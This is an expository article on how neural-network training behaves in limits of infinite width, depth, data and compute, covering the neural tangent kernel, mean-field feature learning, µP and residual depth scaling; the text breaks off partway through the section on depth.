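# How neural-network training behaves as model size, data and compute grow without bound

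## What does it mean to take a training run to a limit?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer starts with random values for the parameters and changes them little by little until the function does its job, such as predicting the next word of a text. The largest networks have more than a trillion parameters, too many to follow one at a time, so researchers take two other approaches. Theorists ask what training would do in a network of infinite size, or over an infinite time, because the mathematics is often simpler there. Experimenters train a series of smaller networks, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Both make statements about a limit, the value that one quantity approaches as another grows without bound. The usefulness of such a statement depends a good deal on what grows and what stays fixed.

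### The parts of a training run

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training system into an architecture, a data set, a task and a learning rule. A researcher can inspect all of these and record every parameter at every moment of training. The difficulty, in their view, is that the parts interact in ways that are hard to calculate.

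The architecture is the form of the function. A typical network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of parameters (the weights) and puts the results through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, which is also the length of the list it puts out. The depth of the network is the number of layers. Most deep networks today also have residual connections, which means that a layer adds its output to what it received:

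$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. Each layer then only has to correct its input, and a signal can pass through many layers without being lost. The language model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has 61 layers and a width of 7,168.

A network's size depends more on its width than on its depth, because a layer of width $n$ needs tables of about $n \times n$ weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has roughly 12 × depth × width² parameters. A transformer with 48 layers of width 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters.

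The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does its task. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run whose loss ended at roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% on the right token.

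Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small move in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$$

In this formula, $\theta_k$ stands for all the parameters after $k$ steps, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Real runs refine this rule and change the learning rate as they go, but the principle is the same. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a sample of the data, called a batch. Each batch in the Instella-MoE run had 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 17 million tokens. The run covered 7.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 423,000 steps.

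There is a simple estimate of what all this costs. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, derives the factor of six. Running the network forward takes two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more, for a total of six, because it requires two sets of derivatives, one with respect to the weights and one with respect to the layer's inputs.

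Mixture-of-experts networks hold many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them on any one token, so $N$ should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. That part grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

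### What can grow, and what stays fixed

Substituting the formula for a transformer's size into the formula for compute shows that compute is proportional to width² × depth × batch size × number of steps. Li starts from this product in *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit* and observes that a full theory of scaling would take all of its factors to infinity together. That is too hard at present, so most theoretical work takes width and depth to infinity and keeps data and training finite.

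| What grows | What stays fixed | What the limit describes |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Depth, data, number of steps | Layers with infinitely many units |
| Depth | Width, data, number of steps | A signal that changes continuously on its way through the network |
| Data | The network | The best that a network of this size can learn from unlimited examples |
| Training time | The network and the data set | The place where training finally settles, if it settles |
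| Batch size | The network, number of steps | Steps free of sampling noise |
| Compute | Only a rule for dividing it | Whatever the rule makes of it |

Compute differs from model size and data because it can be used to increase either one. A hundred times more compute could train a network ten times as wide, or the same network on a hundred times more tokens, so "infinite compute" is meaningless until someone specifies which one grows.

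Real models also do not grow along the axes that are easiest to analyse. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the model with 32 billion parameters is only a quarter wider than the one with 7 billion (5,120 against 4,096). The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has the same 61 layers and width of 7,168 as DeepSeek-V3, but more parameters, 1.6 trillion in total. Most of the increase comes from the experts, which number 384 per layer instead of 256 and are each 50% wider. A theorem about ever wider layers does not obviously apply to that kind of growth. Simon and colleagues list the number and size of experts among the further directions that theorists have to sort out.

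The learning rate has a limit too, though here the quantity shrinks to zero. If the steps get smaller and nothing else changes, training just stops moving. The useful limit keeps the product of learning rate and number of steps fixed, treats that product as a time $t$, and so packs more and more tiny steps into the same stretch of time. The result is gradient flow, training that runs in continuous time:

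$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

A model with one parameter $\theta$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ gives a simple example. The gradient is $\theta$, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the parameter by $1-\eta$. Suppose the parameter starts at 1 and training lasts one unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Ten steps with learning rate 0.1 leave the parameter at 0.349, and a hundred steps with learning rate 0.01 leave it at 0.366. Gradient flow leaves it at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368, so gradient descent is already close at the larger learning rate and closer at the smaller one.

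With a learning rate of 2.5, however, each step multiplies the parameter by −1.5, and training overshoots further every time. Gradient flow never overshoots, so the limit leaves out any effect that depends on large steps. This omission matters because ordinary training on the full data set tends to run right at the edge of this instability, as Simon and colleagues describe.

### Fresh data and repeated data

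The table lists data and training time separately, but they are distinct only if the run uses some of its data more than once. When every batch is new, the number of tokens is batch size times steps, so training longer means using more data. If a run instead makes repeated passes over a fixed data set (each full pass is an epoch), the number of steps can go to infinity while the amount of data stays the same.

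*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares training on fresh data with training on reused data. In its "Ideal World", a network sees only new examples from the source. In its "Real World", the same network trains for the same number of steps but draws its examples repeatedly from a fixed set. The difference in test error between the two measures the effect of reusing examples. This difference need not be small after long training, because a large enough network can fit every example in a fixed set perfectly, which doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new ones.

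The first and largest stage of language-model training has mostly used fresh data, with little repetition. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for instance, trained its models "essentially without repetition". But even a single pass over text that contains duplicates repeats some data. Pythia, a family of open models, trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), that is just under one epoch of the Pile, a public collection of text, but about one and a half epochs of the Pile with duplicates removed.

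### When the order of the limits matters

Suppose now that two quantities go to infinity. Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, and consider the expression

$$\frac{N}{N+D}$$

Consider the expression $N/(N+D)$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. It is a simple illustration, not something a network computes. If $D$ is fixed and $N$ grows, the expression approaches 1. This limit is the same for every $D$, so letting $D$ grow afterwards doesn't change it. If instead $N$ is fixed and $D$ grows first, the limit is 0, and letting $N$ grow afterwards doesn't change that either. If both grow together with $N = cD$, the expression equals $c/(1+c)$ at every size, which is 1/2 with one token per parameter and 1/21 with twenty. The expression therefore has no definite value "for infinite parameters and infinite data" until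 we specify how the two grow.

A joint limit is one in which two quantities grow together in a fixed relation. For width and depth, *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes the sequential limit, with width first and then depth, from the proportional limit, in which their ratio is constant. The limits commute if the result is the same whichever route is taken. Checking both sequential orders isn't enough to show this. For example, $ND/(N^2+D^2)$ tends to 0 whichever of $N$ and $D$ goes to infinity first, but it equals 1/2 whenever $N = D$. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, therefore use a stricter definition, which requires the network's output to approach the same value whenever the smaller of width and depth goes to infinity, however the other behaves.

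The limit can depend on how width and depth grow relative to each other. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, Hayou and Yang (2023) measured the value of one unit in the last layer of 500-layer plain networks (no residual connections) over 10,000 random draws of the weights. With a width of 10,000, the values followed a bell curve almost exactly, as theory predicts when width goes to infinity before depth. With a width of 500, extreme values were far more common. Both networks are large, but the ratio of width to depth is 20 in the first and 1 in the second. For residual networks with suitably scaled layers, Hayou and Yang proved that the statistics they studied have the same limit however width and depth go to infinity.

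Parameters and data are the pair that matters most for large training runs. A limit with infinitely many parameters and a fixed data set describes a network that can fit all its data perfectly, and Simon and colleagues note that this limit misses how loss varies with model size. They think a joint limit of parameters and data is probably necessary, because developers who want the most from their compute increase both.

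### Why an infinite system can describe a finite one

Physicists have long used limits this way. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. Its derivation assumes infinitely many particles, but it describes the air in a room very well. Pressure is an average over many molecules striking a wall, and the chance variation in an average of $m$ independent contributions shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the variation is less than one part in a hundred billion.

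The gas law is itself a joint limit. If gas is pumped into a rigid tank forever, the pressure goes to infinity, and if a fixed amount of gas expands forever, the pressure goes to zero. The pressure approaches a finite, nonzero value only if the amount of gas and the volume grow in proportion. That value depends on the density, which corresponds to $c$ above.

A layer of a network also has many units, and their combined effect on the next layer is a kind of average, but the number of units is much smaller. For a width $m$ of 7,168, $1/\sqrt{m}$ is a little over 1%. We need experiments to find out whether real networks are close to their infinite versions.

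The gas law also idealizes molecules as points that do not attract one another, so it fails in a strongly compressed gas however much gas there is. Similarly, a result about infinitely wide linear networks may be wrong for a transformer because the transformer isn't linear, and making it wider would not make it more linear.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims about very large networks rest on quite different sorts of support, and it is worth keeping these apart.

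Zhang and Hayou proved that the large-width and large-depth limits commute during training for an idealized network, with an error of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{\text{width}} + 1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$. The network is linear with residual connections, and training clips the gradient, which caps the size of each step. Without the cap, the average squared output after a single step grows without bound as depth increases at any fixed width, even though very large outputs become increasingly rare. The theorem covers only a fixed number of steps, and its constant may depend on that number. It does not cover runs that get longer as the network grows, which is how developers scale in practice.

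A calculation in a simplified model covers more than a theorem but offers a weaker guarantee. The one-parameter loss above is a small example. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) is a more substantial one, which derived the same commutation for the whole course of training three years before that theorem. Its derivations are "at the level of rigor of physics", and it leaves a proof for later. Such a calculation may well be right, but nobody has fully justified some of its steps, so agreement with simulations is important evidence.

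The third kind is a scaling law, a curve fitted to experiments and extended beyond them. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The fit doesn't assume that the network is linear or infinitely wide, since the measurements come from real transformers trained on real text. But the fit doesn't show how far the pattern continues. In the formula, the loss goes to zero as the parameters go to infinity, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The formula could predict the loss well for a model ten times larger than any they trained and still be wrong about the limit.

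## What happens to training as a network is made ever wider?

How a network trains as it gets wider depends on how the designer scales its output with width. One choice leads to the lazy regime, in which an infinitely wide network trains like a linear model with fixed features, and theorists can solve its training exactly. Another leads to the feature-learning (or rich) regime, in which the hidden layers keep adapting to the data however wide they are. In both regimes, the network starts with random weights.

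### The untrained network

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, which this literature calls neurons:

$$f(x) = s\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ multiplies the input $x$ by its incoming weights $w_i$, applies the nonlinear function $\phi$, and contributes to the output with weight $a_i$. The output scale $s$ is fixed during training but may depend on $n$. Before training, all the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

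The output is then a sum of $n$ independent terms that are as likely to be negative as positive. They mostly cancel, leaving a total with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, so with $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$ the size of the output doesn't depend on the width. By the central limit theorem, the output's distribution over random draws of the weights approaches a bell curve. In the limit, the outputs at any finite set of inputs also have a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal derived this for one hidden layer in 1994. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks by taking the layers to infinite width one after another.

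A Gaussian process with mean zero is completely specified by its kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. For a deep network, each layer's kernel follows from the one before:

$$K^{\ell}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big]$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from $K^{\ell-1}$, while $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and of the biases, the constants that each neuron adds. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. In a ReLU network with no biases and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the signals from two perpendicular inputs of equal length have a correlation of 0 at first, 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.49 after two. An untrained network's architecture and the variances of its weights thus determine how similar its responses to two inputs are.

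This kernel can make predictions without any gradient steps. The method is Bayesian. It averages all the random functions the process could produce that agree with the training data, and a formula gives this average directly. Lee and colleagues compared it with trained, fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 45,000 training photographs, the ReLU version of the Gaussian process classified 55.7% of the test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best trained network. On MNIST, with 50,000 training digits, the figures were 98.75% and 98.64%. The Gaussian process did better in 11 of their 12 comparisons, and the trained networks came closer to it as they got wider.

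So random features can do quite well, at least in this setting. But a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, and 56% is a poor score on CIFAR-10. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about architectures that suit photographs better.

### How far does one neuron move?

Now train the network on a single example with target $y$ and squared loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$, and write $e = y - f$ for the error. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the outgoing weight of neuron $i$ by

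$$\Delta a_i = \eta\, s\, e\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

and its incoming weights by a similar expression, also proportional to $\eta s$. To find the effect on the output, multiply each neuron's change by $s$ once more and add up. For a small step this gives

$$\Delta f \approx \eta\, s^2 e \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(w_i\cdot x)^2 + a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)^2\,|x|^2\Big]$$

The terms in this sum are squares, so they cannot cancel, and the sum grows in proportion to $n$. The output therefore moves by an amount proportional to $\eta s^2 n$. Keeping the learning speed constant as the network gets wider requires holding this product fixed, and the table shows two ways to do this.

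| | Lazy | Feature-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale $s$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Learning rate $\eta$ | Fixed | Proportional to $n$ |
| Size of the output before training | Fixed | About $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Movement of one neuron, $\eta s$ | About $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Fixed |
| Movement of the output, $\eta s^2 n$ | Fixed | Fixed |

Suppose the width is 10,000 and all the other constants equal 1. In the lazy case, each neuron moves by 0.01, which changes the output by 0.0001. With the other scaling, each neuron moves by 1, which also changes the output by 0.0001 because the output scale is a hundred times smaller. In both cases, the 10,000 changes add up to 1.

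The output can change a lot even though every neuron barely moves, because the neurons' changes are coordinated. The initial output is small relative to the number of neurons because their random contributions cancel. During training, the gradient moves all the neurons in directions that reduce the same error, so the changes in their contributions add up.

For a general output scale $s = n^{-p}$, keeping the speed of learning fixed means that each neuron moves by about $n^{p-1}$. If $p < ½$, the initial output grows without bound. If $½ \le p < 1$, the neurons' movement goes to zero, so training is lazy. If $p > 1$, their movement grows without bound. Only $p = 1$ gives a limit in which the neurons move by a fixed amount. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, reach the same conclusion for networks of any depth.

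### The lazy regime

When the weights hardly move, the network's output is almost a linear function of them, and the gradients at the start of training act as the fixed features of a linear model. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, made this precise with a new kernel, the neural tangent kernel or NTK. It is the inner product of the output's parameter gradients at two inputs:

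$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}$$

The sum runs over all the parameters. The kernel is large when the parameters that affect the output at $x$ also affect it at $x'$ in the same way, so that training on one input changes the output at the other. In gradient flow under squared loss, with training examples $x_1,\dots,x_P$ and targets $y_1,\dots,y_P$, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

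$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_j)\,\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

This equation holds at any width. In an ordinary network, however, $\Theta$ depends on the weights and changes along with them, which makes the equation hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit $\Theta$ takes a definite value at the start and keeps it during training. The two-layer network with $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$ shows why:

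$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big]$$

The kernel is an average over $n$ independent neurons, so the particular random initial weights matter less as $n$ grows. Training moves each neuron by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it doesn't change the average in the limit. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, so the labels have no effect on it.

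The proof takes the layers to infinite width one at a time, assumes gradient flow and a smooth nonlinearity, and covers a fixed period of training. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. However, Jacot and colleagues think the smoothness assumptions are not strictly necessary, and they use ReLU in their experiments.

With a constant kernel, the training equation is linear. The values $\Theta(x_j,x_k)/P$ form a $P\times P$ matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors over the training examples that keeps its shape during training. After time $t$, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has shrunk to $e^{-\lambda t}$ times its initial size.

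A case with two training examples shows what this means. Let the matrix be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.505 & 0.495\\ 0.495 & 0.505\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries are almost equal, so the network treats the two inputs as nearly the same. The eigenvector $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue 1, represents an error that both examples share. The eigenvector $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 0.01, represents a difference between their errors. Suppose the targets are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0. By time 5, the shared part of the error is almost gone, but the outputs are 0.52 and 0.47. The network has learned the average of the targets and very little of the difference. The outputs don't reach 0.997 and 0.003 until time 500, a hundred times as long.

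Jacot and colleagues measured such eigenvalues on 512 MNIST digits, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the limiting kernel. The three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first corresponds to a pattern that is almost constant across the digits, so training corrects errors in the average output about 42 times as fast as errors in the next pattern. They take this spread as a reason to stop training early, because the patterns with small eigenvalues typically contain more of the noise in the data.

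If no eigenvalue is zero, every error pattern eventually disappears and the network fits all its training examples. This isn't obvious in advance, because the loss can have a complicated shape as a function of the weights, and gradient steps might not find a perfect fit. For new inputs, the final prediction is that of kernel regression plus a random remainder from the initial function. Kernel regression is a standard statistical method that combines the training targets according to the kernel.

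### How lazy are real networks?

Jacot and colleagues themselves provided some of the first evidence. They trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and compared the kernel before and after. At width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed, while at width 500 it visibly grew. In another test, they chose the target so that the initial error consisted only of the second MNIST pattern. In theory, this error should shrink without any other error appearing. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 came progressively closer to this prediction. The narrower networks also seemed to learn faster, probably because their kernels grew during training.

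These tests show that networks with the lazy scaling approach the lazy limit, but not whether that limit describes networks people want to use. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, report an experiment that bears more directly on this second question. They trained convolutional networks, an architecture for images, on CIFAR-10 for a few epochs. They set up the lazy and feature-learning scalings to give identical networks at width 64, then increased the width under each. Wider networks had a higher test loss with the lazy scaling and a lower one with the feature-learning scaling.

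Since larger models generally do better in practice, this result suggests that the lazy limit is the wrong idealization for them. It is also consistent with the Gaussian-process result, though the two seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found no clear advantage from learned features in fully connected networks, but convolutional networks trained on photographs may have more useful features to learn.

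Simon and colleagues also object that linearized networks often lead to overly pessimistic estimates of how many examples a network needs, citing Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) and Vyas and colleagues (2022). In some simplified settings, the target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional space. The NTK of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights treats all directions alike, because the weights are drawn without knowledge of the target. A network that learns features can find the relevant directions and concentrate on them, and theorists have proved for several targets of this type that it needs fewer examples than the NTK.

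Fine-tuning, the later and usually shorter training that adapts a pretrained language model to a task, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that it is close to linear. This is plausible, since a pretrained model already has useful features and may need only small changes to its weights. But Jacot and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem starts from random weights. The kernel for fine-tuning would be the one at the pretrained weights, which contains whatever pretraining has learned, so the features would still have to be learned in pretraining.

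### The feature-learning regime

With $s = 1/n$, the output of the two-layer network is an average over its neurons. Their order makes no difference to an average, so the network is fully described by a distribution $\rho$, which gives the share of neurons with each combination of weights $(a,w)$:

$$f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)\;\longrightarrow\;\int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(a,w)$$

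Training changes this distribution. With a learning rate of $\eta_0 n$ and an error of $e_j$ on example $j$, gradient flow moves each neuron according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta_0}{P}\sum_j e_j\,\phi(w\cdot x_j),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{\eta_0}{P}\sum_j e_j\,a\,\phi'(w\cdot x_j)\,x_j$$

The width no longer appears. A neuron's movement depends on its own weights and on the errors $e_j$, and the errors depend on the other neurons only through $\rho$. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory, since each particle responds to the average effect of all the others and not to each one separately. If $v(a,w)$ is the velocity given by the two equations, the distribution evolves like the density of a fluid:

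$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\rho\,v)$$

At infinite width, every random draw of the initial weights gives the same starting distribution. The initial output is exactly zero, and at each later time the network computes the same function for every draw. In the lazy limit, by contrast, the initial function is random, and part of it remains in the predictions after training.

An experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), which Simon and colleagues reran, shows how the neurons move. A "student" network with 200 neurons learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons. The inputs have two coordinates, so each neuron's incoming weights can be plotted as a point in the plane. The student's output is the average over its neurons times a multiplier $\alpha$, which varies between runs.

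With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student's weights grow a good deal and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With $\alpha = 30$, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. The student has to reorganize its weights to fit the targets when the multiplier is small, but not when it is large, because a large multiplier turns small changes in the weights into large changes in the output.

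Both students have the same width, so a network need not be extremely wide to be lazy, and a real network can lie anywhere between the two regimes. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the change from one regime to the other with a phase transition in physics, but note that whether there is a sharp transition depends on the model.

A case that Pehlevan and Bordelon work through shows how the kernel itself adapts to the task. The network has two layers and no nonlinearity, and the training inputs are all at right angles to one another and equally long. The output scale is $1/(\gamma n)$ and the learning rate is proportional to $\gamma^2 n$, so a larger $\gamma$ means more feature learning at the same initial speed. Two numbers are enough to follow the training. One is $f$, the part of the network's outputs that lies along the pattern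 of targets. It starts at 0 and should reach $y$. The other is $H$, which measures how strongly the hidden layer represents that pattern and starts at 1. They obey

$$\frac{df}{dt} = c\,H\,(y-f),\qquad H^2 = 1+\gamma^2 f^2$$

with $c$ a constant. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, $H$ stays at 1 and the error decays exponentially, as in the lazy regime. With $\gamma = 3$ and $y = 1$, $H$ rises to $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, so the last part of the error shrinks about three times as fast as it would in a lazy network. In all other directions the hidden representation stays as it was. The NTK along the target pattern is $2H$, so this kernel depends on the labels, unlike the fixed kernel of the lazy regime.

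### Scaling every layer: µP

In a deep network, the designer has to choose a scaling for each layer. Pehlevan and Bordelon impose three conditions that must hold at any width: each layer's signal starts at a fixed size, the output changes at a fixed speed, and the signal in every hidden layer changes by a fixed amount. The maximal update parameterization (µP), which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021, meets all three. It is called maximal because its updates are as large as they can be without diverging as width increases.

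The rules are easiest to see from the numbers that a layer actually multiplies its inputs by. The table gives their typical size at the start of training and their typical change in one step of plain gradient descent, leaving out constants that don't depend on width.

| Layer | µP: start | µP: change | Lazy: start | Lazy: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Hidden to hidden | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n^{3/2}$ |
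| Output | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |

In the middle row, each neuron adds up $n$ inputs. Its initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ give a sum whose size doesn't depend on $n$. The changes from training line up with the incoming signal and don't cancel, so a change of $1/n$ in each weight is enough to change the sum by an amount that doesn't depend on $n$ either.

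At width 10,000, a hidden weight in µP starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, or 1%, in a step, but the neuron's total input changes by as much as its original size. With the lazy scaling, each weight changes by about 0.000001 and the total input by 0.01. Individual hidden weights may therefore change very little relative to their initial values even in the feature-learning regime, so their movement alone is a poor guide to which regime a deep network is in.

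Several equivalent setups produce these sizes. One, for plain gradient descent, uses the same learning rate at every width, starts all the weights with a variance proportional to $1/n$, and multiplies the input layer's result by $\sqrt{n}$ and the output layer's by $1/\sqrt{n}$. Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. The "change" columns therefore show how to scale the learning rates with these optimizers. Under µP, the rate for hidden and output weights should fall like $1/n$, while the rate for input weights stays fixed.

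As Simon and colleagues summarize the theory, every scaling whose limit neither explodes nor becomes trivial leads either to fixed features, as in the lazy regime, or to evolving features, as in µP. µP is also useful in practice because it allows hyperparameter transfer, meaning that a learning rate that works for a narrow network also tends to work for a wide one.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

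µP tells a designer how to obtain a feature-learning limit, but not what the network does there. For one hidden layer, the distribution $\rho$ answers that question. In deeper networks a neuron in the second hidden layer has $n$ incoming weights, so as the width goes to infinity there is no longer a fixed, finite list of numbers to describe it.

Bordelon and Pehlevan avoided this problem in 2022 with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. Their theory describes a neuron by its activity, the total input it receives on each training example at each moment of training. It also uses two kinds of averages over the neurons in a layer. One, $\Phi(t,s)$, measures how similar the layer's signals are for a pair of examples at times $t$ and $s$. The other, $G(t,s)$, measures the same similarity for the gradients that flow back through the layer.

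At infinite width these averages are no longer random. Once they are known, the neurons within a layer become statistically independent, and each follows an equation with roughly this form:

$$\text{activity at time } t = \text{random Gaussian part} + \gamma\times\text{accumulated effect of training up to } t$$

The Gaussian part comes from the initial weights, and $\gamma$ again sets the amount of feature learning. When $\gamma = 0$, only the Gaussian part remains and the kernel stays constant during training, so the theory includes the lazy regime as a special case.

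The averages determine how the neurons behave, and the neurons in turn determine the averages, so a solution has to make the two agree. One can start from a guess for the averages, simulate many independent neurons, compute new averages from them, and repeat until the averages stop changing. In deeper networks, the forward signal and the backward gradient pass through the same initial weights, so they are not independent, and the equations contain additional terms to account for this.

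Atanasov and colleagues train a linear network to tell apart the first two classes of CIFAR-10, then measure how similar the signals for pairs of images are in each of five layers. The dynamical mean-field solution reproduces the learned features, which the NTK limit misses. This is encouraging, but a linear network with two classes is one of the simplest cases of feature learning. The derivation is also a physicist's calculation, in the sense of the previous section, rather than a full proof.

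The computation needed to solve the equations limits what the theory can predict. Each kind of average has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of times, so a run of 100 steps on 100 examples requires $(100\times100)^2$, or a hundred million, entries per layer for each kind, while a language model trains on trillions of tokens. Pehlevan and Bordelon also keep the number of examples fixed as the width goes to infinity, and they note that letting both grow together might change the results.

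## What changes when the network is also made ever deeper?

The networks in the previous section grew wider but kept a fixed number of layers. A residual network adds each block's output to a running sum, called the residual stream, so a deeper network has more terms in the sum. If the terms don't shrink as their number grows, the sum grows without bound. Theorists have focused on two ways of shrinking them, which lead to different infinitely deep networks.

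### Adding up the blocks

Let $L$ be the number of blocks, and multiply each block's contribution by a factor $s$:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + s\,F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Most transformers normalize the stream before it enters a block. Before training, each number that a block puts out therefore has about the same variance, say 1, and is uncorrelated with what the stream already contains. The variances then simply add:

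$$\mathrm{Var}(h_L) = \mathrm{Var}(h_0) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(h_0) + Ls^2$$

With $s=1$, a hundred blocks add a variance of 100. With $s=1/\sqrt L$, they add 1, as would any other number of blocks. With $s=1/L$, they add only $1/L$.

Without normalization, the stream grows much faster, because a larger stream also makes each block's output larger. In the linear networks of Zhang and Hayou, each block multiplies the variance by $1+s^2$. A hundred blocks with $s=1$ multiply it by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. With $s=1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ blocks, the total factor is $(1+1/L)^L$, which is 2.70 for a hundred blocks and never exceeds $e$.

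The changes that training makes, by contrast, add up across blocks as they do across neurons, so training should change each block's contribution to the stream by about $1/L$. Both $s=1/L$ and $s=1/\sqrt L$ allow this with a suitable learning rate. Under Adam, the learning rate for the blocks' weights stays the same at every depth if $s=1/L$, and falls like $1/\sqrt L$ if $s=1/\sqrt L$.

| | $s=1/\sqrt L$ | $s=1/L$ |
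|---|---|---|
| Initial contribution of one block | $1/\sqrt L$ | $1/L$ |
| All initial contributions together | Fixed | $1/\sqrt L$ |
| Change in one block's weights | $1/\sqrt L$ | Fixed |
| Resulting change in its contribution | $1/L$ | $1/L$ |
| All these changes together | Fixed | Fixed |

### A smooth path or a random walk

To take the limit, place block $\ell$ at the position $\tau=\ell/L$, so that the network always runs from 0 to 1 and more blocks just divide this interval more finely. With $s=1/L$, the stream changes by $1/L$ times the block's output over a distance of $1/L$. The random parts of neighbouring blocks average out, and the stream follows an ordinary differential equation:

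$$\frac{dh}{d\tau} = b(h,\tau)$$

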